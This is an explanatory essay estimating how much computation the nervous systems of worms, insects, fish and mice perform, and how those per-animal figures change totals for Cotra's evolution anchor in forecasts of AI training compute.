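The spike-based formula includes computation both at synapses and in neurons' firing decisions. At the middle of Carlsmith's ranges (0.3 spikes per second at each synapse, 10 FLOP per spike and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions), the human brain's synapses need about 9.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s and its firing decisions about 8.6 × 10^14. Scaling the total by neuron count alone or synapse count alone therefore scales about half of it by the wrong count.

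The table uses the same middle values for each animal. Its last column shows how much the total changes when the computation assumed for firing decisions rises from 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, with everything else unchanged.

| | Synapses per neuron | Firing decisions as a share of the total | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3,700 | 48% | 90-fold |
| Mouse | 3,100 | 51% | 110-fold |
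| Honeybee | 1,000 | 77% | 320-fold |
| Fruit fly | 390 | 90% | 790-fold |
| Worm | 25 | 99% | 5,700-fold |

Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected firing decisions to be a negligible part of the human total because the brain has so many more synapses than neurons. But the method checks neurons for spikes frequently, which roughly offsets that difference. A worm has only 25 synapses per neuron, so firing decisions make up almost all of its estimate, even though most of its neurons never fire.

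The firing-decision cost is also the least certain of the human parameters. Its range covers a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 for the FLOP per spike and 10 for the firing rate. Carlsmith took it from a list of other people's neuron models and relied on Izhikevich's operation counts without verifying them. Even for one type of model, the cost can vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on the time step. Some simulations of integrate-and-fire neurons need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how a network synchronizes, while others recognize numbers and predict sequences with steps of a full millisecond.

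An example that Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy technical advisor, suggested to Carlsmith helps explain why it is harder to estimate the computation of neurons with few synapses. A model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a non-linear function taking 10 FLOP uses 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to 1,120 FLOP, or 11% more. A worm neuron with 25 inputs would use 35 FLOP in the simple version, and ten branches would add the same 110 FLOP, making its total about four times as large.

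The branches of a dendrite form a tree, so they can't outnumber the inputs. This limits the increase to about 11-fold for a neuron of any size. The example doesn't show how often the model has to repeat the calculation.

Scaling by synapses probably gives too low a figure for the worm. The lowest estimate for firing decisions in Carlsmith's range, one FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds, comes to 3 × 10^4 FLOP/s for 302 neurons, which is more than the 2.4 × 10^4 FLOP/s that scaling by synapses gives for the whole animal. Scaling by neurons comes within a factor of four of the middle time-step estimate, 9 × 10^5 FLOP/s, but this looks like a coincidence. The 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron covers spikes and thousands of synapses, whereas a typical worm neuron doesn't spike and has far fewer synapses.

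An ant neuron uses about a tenth of a human neuron's power and, if it resembles a fly neuron, has about a tenth as many synapses. This is a mild reason to think the neuron-based figures for insects are too high.

### Mice, fish, frogs and lizards

The human parameters should carry over better to small vertebrates, partly because much of the evidence for them came from small vertebrates. Carlsmith cites many recordings of firing rates in rat neurons, nearly all below 10 spikes per second. Several of the neuron models he discusses predict spikes in the retinas of salamanders, mice or rabbits. One simple model of salamander and rabbit retinal cells produced spike trains about as close to the real ones as the real ones were to each other when the researchers repeated the stimulus. Another predicted spikes in a rat's hippocampus during a memory task with about 95% accuracy. He lists no tests of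 how well a model predicts spikes in an invertebrate neuron.

At the middle of the human ranges, the mouse's synapses and firing decisions each need about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, for a total of 1.4 × 10^12. The total would rise to 3 × 10^12 if neurons averaged one spike per second, and to 2 × 10^13 if they averaged 10, the top of the range that researchers usually record, though recordings are biased toward active cells.

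Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain also scale roughly with neuron count from human to mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and a mouse brain 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or around 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron in both cases. That is about 10,000 times the per-neuron figure implied by Carlsmith's central estimate, probably because the simulations update every synapse at every time step. The compute needed per neuron seems to be similar in the two species, whatever its true value.

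A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, so its firing decisions need 10^9 FLOP/s. It may have 40 million or 600 million synapses, which would need between 1.2 × 10^8 and 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The total is 1.1 to 2.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s, about the same as for a fruit fly.

The larva's average firing rate is unknown, although no other vertebrate brain has had so much of its activity recorded. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings cover about 80% of the larva's brain, but calcium imaging usually takes only 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to count spikes. If the average were 5 spikes per second, the estimate for the larva would be between 3 × 10^9 and 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Researchers could measure the rate fairly soon with voltage imaging, which resolves single spikes and, Zanichelli and colleagues report, now reaches tens of thousands of neurons at once.

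For small adult fish, frogs and lizards, the neuron count is itself an assumption, taken here as 10 million, give or take a factor of three. At 10 million neurons with 1,000 to 3,000 synapses each, firing decisions would need 10^11 FLOP/s and synapses 3 to 9 × 10^10, for a total of 1.3 to 1.9 × 10^11.

These animals also run at different temperatures from a human or a mouse. Their bodies are mostly about as warm as their surroundings, and ion channels and chemical reactions slow down in the cold. As a rule of thumb, biological rates change by a factor Q of two to three for every 10 °C. If both the firing rate and the number of updates a model needs fall in step with temperature T, one can divide the estimate by

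Q^((37 − T)/10)

The temperature correction is a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 for a zebrafish in 28 °C water, 4 to 9 for a frog at 17 °C, and only about 1.2 for a lizard that has warmed itself to 35 °C. It lowers the larva's total to between 4 × 10^8 and 1.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The corrected totals are 5 × 10^10 to 1 × 10^11 FLOP/s for an adult fish, 1.4 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^10 for a frog, and 1 × 10^11 to 1.7 × 10^11 for a lizard.

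The correction may be too large for species that evolved in the cold, since natural selection could have given them faster channels. It also implies that matching the same frog takes two or three times as many FLOP/s on a day that is 10 °C warmer. This is odd but reasonable, because a computer that matches the frog has to match its actual speed.

### All the methods side by side

All figures in the table are in FLOP/s, and the spike-based ones for fish, frogs and lizards include the temperature correction. The comparison between bees and an image classifier isn't in the table because it covers a single task.

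| Method | Worm | Fruit fly | Honeybee | Zebrafish larva | Small adult fish, frog or lizard | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human figure scaled by neurons | 3.5 × 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Human figure scaled by synapses | 2.4 × 10^4 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^8 to 1.9 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^10 to 10^11 | 7 × 10^11 |
| Spike-based, middle values | 3 × 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^8 to 1.5 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^10 to 1.7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
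| Time-step, middle values | 9 × 10^5 | none | none | none | none | none |
| Energy, at the human rate per joule | more than 10^5 | 4 × 10^7 to 3 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^8 | none | none | none |
| Simulations | 7 × 10^8 to 10^11 | 10^9 to 3 × 10^12 | none | 5 × 10^8, scaled from one region | none | 5 × 10^12 to 10^16 |
| Spread without simulations | 150-fold | 40-fold | 30-fold | 15-fold | 12-fold | 2-fold |
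| Spread with simulations | 4 million-fold | 75,000-fold | 30-fold | 15-fold | 12-fold | 14,000-fold |

The mouse estimates agree closely, but the three that don't use simulations all depend on the same human parameters, so an error in those parameters would affect all three. The estimate for the mouse is 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s with every parameter at the low end of Carlsmith's ranges and 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s with every parameter at the high end. This 3,000-fold range is a better measure of the uncertainty than the close agreement. The spreads for the larva and for small adult vertebrates are modest partly because researchers have applied few methods to them.

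The simulation figures deserve little weight because they depend so much on the time step the programmers chose. For the worm, the time-step estimate deserves the most weight, since it is the only one based on how the animal's neurons signal. For insects, the energy figures favor the synapse-based scaling. A range from the synapse-based to the neuron-based figure seems fair, which gives about 2 × 10^8 to 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s for a fly and 3 × 10^9 to 10^10 for a bee. If the human figure is right, reasonable middle figures are around 10^9 for the zebrafish larva and 10^12 for the mouse.

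### Whether spikes carry the signal

Size helps explain why some animals can manage without spikes. A voltage change that spreads along a fiber without a spike shrinks with distance:

V(x) = V(0) × e^(−x/λ)

Here x is the distance traveled and λ is the distance over which the signal falls to 37% of its starting size. If λ is half a millimeter, an illustrative value, the signal keeps 82% of its size after a tenth of a millimeter and less than 0.01% after five millimeters. Carlsmith mentions this decay as a limit on how far graded signals can matter in axons. A mouse brain is several millimeters across, so signals between distant regions need spikes. A fly's brain has a volume of only 0.04 cubic millimeters, the same as a cube about a third of a millimeter wide.

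The assumption therefore holds well for the mouse and for much of an insect's brain, but it fails for the worm and for the early stages of insect vision. It also fails for vertebrate photoreceptors and the bipolar cells that receive their signals, which don't spike either. These are a small exception in humans, since the eye has about 100 million photoreceptors and the brain has 86 billion neurons.

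The zebrafish larva is difficult to place because it is related to the mouse but has a brain the size of a fly's. A middle estimate is that it has 150 million synapses. If a tenth of them are graded and need 100 updates per second at 3 FLOP per update, the graded synapses would take 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, several times the larva's spike-based total.

Gap junctions could make every vertebrate estimate too low. If a model updates them every millisecond and each chemical synapse receives one spike per second, gap junctions would dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as minor. If the mouse had one gap junction for every hundred synapses and each gap junction took 4,000 FLOP/s, together they would need 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, six times the rest of the estimate. Less frequent updates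 might be enough, especially where gap junctions only synchronize a group of cells.

### Whether neurons are interchangeable

Multiplying a neuron count by a single figure for compute per neuron ignores differences between neurons, which exist even in mammals. In one review that Carlsmith cites, simplified models reproduced 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60% to 100% in fast-spiking interneurons.

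Carlsmith calculates that the artificial network Beniaguev and his colleagues fitted to a simulated pyramidal cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every mouse neuron needed such a network, the mouse would need 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than a million times any of the scaled figures. But when the researchers removed the NMDA receptor currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict its output, so only particular kinds of cells may need the larger network. Carlsmith treats the result as a hint of hidden complexity rather than strong evidence for a higher total.

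Such differences average out in a mouse's total, but a small animal may depend on a few unusual cells. Even an unusual cell may not require much computation. In locusts, for example, one large neuron helps trigger the escape jump when an object approaches on a collision course. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body effectively take a logarithm, multiply and add. A program could do those steps in about a dozen FLOP per update, not counting the work of adding up the neuron's inputs.

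### Whether averages are enough

The human method also assumes that average firing rates and typical connection strengths are enough. In a simulation of a large spiking network, changing one spike out of millions reorganized the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains keep working despite random changes in spike timing, so Carlsmith takes the simulation as a reason to doubt that they depend on the exact timing of every spike. He guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, but not all.

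Studies of a group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives suggest that small circuits tolerate approximation no less than large ones. The group produces the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles, and models with single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons reproduce these rhythms well. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 30 of them takes 3.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Researchers also simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms.

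So even a tiny circuit can tolerate large errors in its individual parts, at least when the task is to keep a rhythm going. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do. A worm faces a similar problem when it goes from crawling forward to reversing, so a model with averaged properties might handle that change badly even if it crawls well.

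An average firing rate is also of little use for a worm, because only a handful of its cells spike, but it makes sense for a fly.

### Whether slow chemical signals are cheap

Carlsmith expects neuropeptides and similar signals to add little to the human total because they are slow and infrequent and act on groups of cells. A neuron may need to fire several hundred spikes to release one vesicle of a peptide, and cells that release oxytocin release about one vesicle every few seconds. If all 70 million neurons in a mouse released one vesicle every three seconds, and a model used 1,000 FLOP per vesicle, the model would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for these signals, or less than 2% of the mouse's total.

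Structural change takes even less computation. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow about 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. If the same share of all the mouse's synapses changes over that time, about 7,000 change per second. Using a million FLOP for each change would add only half a percent.

Glia may matter more for behavior in fish than this accounting suggests. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track whether the fish's recent actions have failed, and then trigger a change in its behavior. A simulated fish without them would presumably persist when a real fish would stop. Including them would still take little computation. If the larva had 100,000 such cells and each took 100 FLOP ten times per second, they would need 10^8 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the total.

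The argument that peptides need little computation because they act slowly is weaker for the worm, since many of its ordinary signals are not much faster than a peptide that acts within about a second. Broadcasting to groups of neurons also saves less computation, because a single message can reach at most 301 other neurons instead of many thousands. Updating every pair of neurons ten times per second instead of once would raise the computation for peptides to 9 × 10^5 FLOP/s, about as much as everything else in the worm's middle estimate.

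## How much the per-animal figure contributes to evolution-anchor totals

Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies three numbers:

total FLOP = animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal × seconds of evolution

Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies 10^21 animals by 10^4 FLOP/s per animal and 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. Using the middle time-step estimate for a worm, 9 × 10^5 FLOP/s, would raise the total to 9 × 10^42 FLOP. The low and high time-step estimates would give 10^42 and 8 × 10^44 FLOP.

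The duration is the least troublesome of the three factors. Cotra dates the first animals with neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. A few lines later she calls the same period about a billion years, or 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Choosing between these values changes the total by at most about a factor of three.

Cotra took the number of nematodes from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?*. Ray (2017) made a separate estimate in *How many neurons are there?*, using soil samples from 12 sites and a survey of 128 seabed studies. Doubling the soil count to allow for worms deeper than ten centimeters gave about 3 × 10^20 nematodes in soil, and the seabed added 9 × 10^19. Twelve sites are few for estimating a world total, but the result is within a factor of three of Cotra's.

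It is less clear which animals belong in the total. Cotra defines the anchor as the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, which includes insects and fish as well as worms. But she describes her inputs as the FLOP/s and population size of the "average ancestor", and humans don't descend from insects or modern nematodes. A count of human ancestors alone would include only one species at a time, probably with far fewer than 10^21 members.

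### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom start from a count of neurons instead of animals. They assume there are 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), and get 10^25. They deliberately chose high values, and say that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

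They then estimate that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate all those neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year. Multiplying by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which can be compared with Cotra's total. Her 10^41 is near the bottom of that range.

The neuron count and the duration are the same at both ends, so the whole range comes from the computation per neuron, which depends on how detailed the neuron model is. The low end looks like a slip. Fitting a billion years into one means running a billion times faster than life, so the required speed is

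10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

The least demanding model that Shulman and Bostrom mention, which represents whole groups of neurons, takes about 1 FLOP/s per neuron. That gives a low end of 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times their figure of 10^31, which would require a model that does one operation per neuron every 17 minutes. Their high end is right, since 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron gives 1.2 × 10^44 FLOP/s. With the low end corrected, the totals run from 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, all above Cotra's.

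The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's claim that even a century of continued hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer they knew of, the Japanese K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, giving 10^31 FLOP/s. That would be just about enough for the simplest model under their printed range, but a thousand times too slow under the corrected one.

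Ray counts only neurons, which helps separate the number of neurons from the computation each one does. Ray estimates that 10^23 to 10^24 neurons are alive today and that the total over the history of life is 10^32 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron living for one year. The historical figure relies partly on a chart of biomass in each period and could be off by about a factor of ten.

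In the same unit, Cotra's 10^21 worms with 302 neurons each come to 10^32 neuron-years, and Shulman and Bostrom's inputs come to 10^34.

| Calculation | Neuron-years | FLOP/s per neuron | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^32 | 33 | 10^41 |
| Ray's count at Cotra's rate | 10^32 to 7 × 10^32 | 33 | 10^41 to 7 × 10^41 |
| Ray's count at the human rate | 10^32 to 7 × 10^32 | 12,000 | 4 × 10^43 to 3 × 10^44 |
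| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | 10^34 | 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 |

Neuron-years differ by a factor of 100 between the first and last rows, while computation per neuron differs by a factor of ten billion within the last row.

### Nematodes, insects and fish by one method

Cotra's sum counts only nematodes. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, Scott Alexander appears to accept that other animals are negligible. That is nearly true by number of individuals, since 10^19 insects are only 1% of 10^21 nematodes. But a fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as a nematode and 7,000 times as many synapses.

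If each fruit fly does 2 × 10^8 to 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, the range suggested earlier, 10^19 flies would do 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP/s, which is 200 to 2,000 times the 10^25 that Cotra gives all nematodes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the methods used for the fly would give a higher figure for the worm than hers. But even at the rate she allows the worm, about 1.3 FLOP/s per synapse, a fly would need 7 × 10^7 FLOP/s and 10^19 flies would need 7 × 10^26, still 70 times her total for nematodes.

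Most of these animals, however, are much smaller than a fruit fly. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined thousands of measurements from around 500 sites and estimated that soil holds about 10^19 arthropods (including insects, spiders and mites), to within a factor of two. About 95% are mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects). The other 5% include ants and termites, which together make up half of the dry weight.

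Nobody has formally counted a springtail's neurons. Ray uses 5,800, a guess by Brian Tomasik that assumes neuron numbers rise in proportion to body size. A better-measured stand-in is the first-stage fruit fly larva, which has 3,000 neurons and about 170 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, a springtail with 5,800 neurons would have about a million synapses.

Fish are the other group that could make up a large share of the total. Ray starts from a sonar-based estimate of ten billion tons of fish in the ocean. If nearly all of that is fish the size of a bristlemouth, which weighs about a third of a gram, there are 2.8 × 10^16 of them. An adult zebrafish of similar size has about 5 million neurons. Reducing Suffering gives a much lower count, 10^13 to 10^15 "or more".

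The table scales the human brain's 10^15 FLOP/s down to each group by synapse count, at 3.2 FLOP/s per synapse, and by neuron count, at 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron for fish is a guess.

| Group | Individuals | Scaled by synapses, FLOP/s | Scaled by neurons, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Soil arthropods, all with a fruit fly's brain | 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
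| Soil arthropods, all with a fly larva's brain | 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Soil arthropods, 95% springtails and 5% fruit flies | 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Small fish, low count | 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Small fish, high count | 2.8 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Humans | 7 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |

Replacing the fly's brain with the larva's lowers the arthropod total about 100-fold when computation is estimated from synapse counts and about 50-fold when it is estimated from neuron counts. The brain size of a typical arthropod is therefore much more uncertain than the number of arthropods. The mix of springtails and flies is the most realistic of the three versions, and more than half of its computation comes from the 5% of animals with larger brains.

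Which group does the most computation depends on the method. The synapse-based estimate is about five times higher for the mixed arthropods than for the nematodes, but the neuron-based estimate is more than twice as high for the nematodes because it doesn't account for how few synapses a worm's neurons have. The time-step estimate, which suits the worm best, gives 9 × 10^26 FLOP/s for all nematodes, and this is within the range for the mixed arthropods. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but the arthropods' contribution is clearly not negligible. Ray reached a similar conclusion from neuron counts alone, with nematodes, land arthropods and fish contributing roughly equal numbers of neurons.

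Adding nematodes, mixed arthropods, fish and humans gives between 1.7 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^27 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that is about 2 × 10^42 to 7 × 10^43 FLOP, or 20 to 700 times Cotra's total. Most of the increase at the lower end comes from the animals she left out, while more than half at the upper end comes from the higher figure for each nematode.

Several things could lower this range. Most of these animals live in soil or water much colder than a human brain, and the correction used earlier for a frog at 17 °C would divide the scaled figures by 4 to 9. Land arthropods have existed for only about two-thirds of the last 600 million years. The calculation also assumes that modern populations are typical. Cotra thinks this is likely for animals with tiny nervous systems, but nobody can check how many worms lived 500 million years ago.

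Other gaps mean the range could be too low. Ray leaves out parasitic nematodes, earthworms and small animals that live on trees, and Rosenberg and colleagues are much less sure about arthropods above ground than about those in soil. Copepods probably add little, since Ray estimates that they and other small drifting animals have 1.6 × 10^21 neurons in total, about 1% of the figure for land arthropods.

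### The share of the uncertainty that comes from each animal

It is easier to compare uncertainties in a product on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

Var(log total) = Var(log FLOP/s per animal) + Var(log population) + Var(log duration)

Suppose the standard deviations are 1.5 orders of magnitude for the FLOP/s per animal, 0.5 for the population and 0.1 for the duration. Each estimate then has about a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of 30 for the per-animal figure, 3 for the population and 1.3 for the duration. The variances are 2.25, 0.25 and 0.01, which sum to 2.51, so the per-animal figure contributes nearly 90% of the total variance.

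These standard deviations are guesses, but the conclusion is fairly robust to errors in them. If the standard deviation of the per-animal figure were 0.75 orders of magnitude instead of 1.5, that figure would still account for 68% of the variance.

The total has a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 40 either way. If a validated worm simulation and better counts for small arthropods reduced the per-animal standard deviation to 0.5 orders of magnitude, the total would be accurate to within a factor of about 5. Knowing exactly how many animals there are, without learning more about what each one computes, would hardly reduce the current uncertainty.

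Errors in the per-animal figure and the population aren't quite independent, because a modeler who picks a larger animal as typical also has to use a smaller population. Going from worms to fruit flies raises the FLOP/s per animal about 7,000-fold at a fixed rate per synapse, but lowers the population 100-fold. The change in population therefore cancels part of the per-animal error, but only the error that comes from the choice of animal. If every neuron takes ten times as much computation as expected, the total rises tenfold whichever animal the modeler picks.

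The estimates so far cover only the computation that evolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much it would take to train a transformative AI, which could be very different. To allow for that, she multiplied her distribution for evolution by another one, centered on no difference, with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude. This adds 25 to the variance, bringing the total to 27.5 and lowering the per-animal share to about 8%. Knowing exactly how much a worm computes would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 5.2 to 5.0. This simplifies the real calculation, since her extra distribution is skewed toward smaller amounts, but the per-animal figure clearly has little influence on the final spread.

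The extra spread is so wide because nobody knows how inefficient evolution was at producing intelligence. Cotra points out that the size of a natural population depends on how many animals its habitat can support, which may be far more than a search for intelligence requires. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, and engineers could design less noisy ones. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that are reliably lethal, and that much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as immunity. They thought a more efficient search could take 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation, and saw no good way to narrow that range.

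Cotra also saw reasons her total might be too low. For example, simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She left the center of her distribution unchanged partly to make up for such omissions, and called this "an easy fudge".

Existing AI systems are evidence that training can take far less computation than the evolution anchor implies. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If all animals together performed 10^25 FLOP/s, they did that much computation in a hundredth of a second; at 10^27 FLOP/s, they did it in a ten-thousandth. Evolution took far longer than either to produce an animal that could play StarCraft, so a hundredfold change in the figure for a worm doesn't affect this argument.

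### Totals based on energy

The energy available to life also gives an upper bound on evolution's computation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, builds on a calculation by Ege Erdil that treats the whole Earth as a computer. The planet's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules per year. By Landauer's principle, that is enough for at most about 10^47 bit erasures per year at 3 kelvin, the temperature of outer space.

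Erdil then makes a series of rough deductions:

- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real physical systems fall short of Landauer's limit by 4 to 5 orders of magnitude.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes into evolution.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy.

That leaves about 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

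Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with a human's computational efficiency. One version divides the brain's FLOP/s by the brain's power use, and the other divides it by the whole body's, which they calculate from daily calories. They reason that a joule used by a human yields more computation than the average joule on Earth, so the result should be an upper bound.

| Conversion from energy | Lower estimate, FLOP | Best guess, FLOP | Upper bound, FLOP |
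|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, with deductions | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Human brain | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |
| Human body | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |

Both human-based upper bounds are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and the best guesses are more than a thousand times lower. If the bounds are correct, they narrowly rule out her total and easily rule out the higher totals that include insects and fish.

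But the bounds don't seem to follow from the method. At the human brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, the Earth's full energy budget over a billion years, 4 × 10^33 joules, would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the upper bound of 6 × 10^40. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore also count only a tiny part of the energy or use a much lower efficiency. They leave the details to a spreadsheet and don't justify a reduction of that size in the text. They posted the summary as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, so an error wouldn't be surprising.

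A more direct approach is to add up the power that nervous systems use. The simulation of a crawling worm gives 2 nanowatts per worm, so 10^21 nematodes would use 2 × 10^12 watts. An ant's neuron uses about 18 picowatts, so a springtail with 5,800 similar neurons would use a tenth of a microwatt, and 9.5 × 10^18 springtails would use 10^12 watts. The remaining 5% of arthropods, at 1 to 6 microwatts per fruit fly brain, would add between 5 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 watts. The total is about 3.5 to 6 × 10^12 watts, or roughly one part in 30,000 of the Earth's energy budget.

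At the human rate per joule, these nervous systems would do 2 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s, or 2 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. This agrees with the lower end of the range from scaling the human figure and is about 30 times the higher of the two human-based bounds. The estimate is still weak, because nobody has measured how much power the nervous system of a worm or a springtail uses.

The energy method still requires an uncertain estimate of animal computation. It uses the FLOP a worm's nervous system does per joule rather than per second, and that number is usually derived from the uncertain figure for the human brain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain would widen the total from 2 to 3 × 10^42 to between 2 × 10^40 and 3 × 10^44. A tenfold error in the human figure causes a tenfold error in an energy-based total, but not in Cotra's.

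### The environment and luck

None of these totals includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argues that a computer can't work out what neurons do without simulating what they sense, just as a program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a whole planet could need enormously more.

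Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation two such worlds would add over the length of evolution. Minecraft would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere running at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s would add 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP. But with 10^21 worms, the atmospheric simulation does only about one operation per worm every nine months, which is too few to give each worm its own smells and grains of soil.

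Simulating a sufficiently detailed world for each worm would add to the per-animal compute, possibly by a lot. Updating the 100,000 particles of OpenWorm's simulated body 100 times per second, at only one FLOP per particle per update, would take 10^7 FLOP/s, about ten times the middle estimate for the worm's neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger's extreme estimate of 10^60 FLOP, which allows one FLOP per second for every atom in every living thing and its surroundings.

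Evolution-anchor totals could also be too low if evolution produced intelligence partly by luck. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if that almost never happens. Shulman and Bostrom take this seriously as an objection to drawing conclusions from evolution's success, because a second run with the same computation might produce nothing intelligent. Correcting for this doesn't depend on the per-animal figure. Erdil estimated that the correction would add at most 6 orders of magnitude to the total, and perhaps none if the abilities that matter appeared within the last 10 million years.

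### The anchor's weight in the forecast

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% probability. She put 80% on anchors that predict less computation, and 10% on training taking more than any of her anchors predict. If the evolution total rose a hundredfold, the average of her combined distribution would rise by about 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn would give the anchor 3% because he considers evolution an inefficient way to search.

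The total matters more to someone who uses it as an upper bound. Sempere finds the anchor persuasive for this purpose because he thinks rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a human. If the total were 10^43 instead of 10^41, computers would have to do a hundred times as much computation before he could be that confident they could produce such intelligence.

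By 2026, the main criticism of the forecast concerned algorithmic progress, not animals. Astral Codex Ten attributes the forecast's late dates mostly to underestimating this progress, meaning better methods that reduce the computation needed for training. Such methods had been tripling the value of each FLOP every year, while Cotra had expected an annual improvement of about 30%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. Over six years the difference compounds to a factor of about 700, and it affects every anchor.

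Astral Codex Ten also reports that keeping only the human brain anchor, with tasks that last hours to days, would barely change the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. The post gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which matches Erdil's figure and is 10,000 times Cotra's, but its conclusion would be the same with either number.
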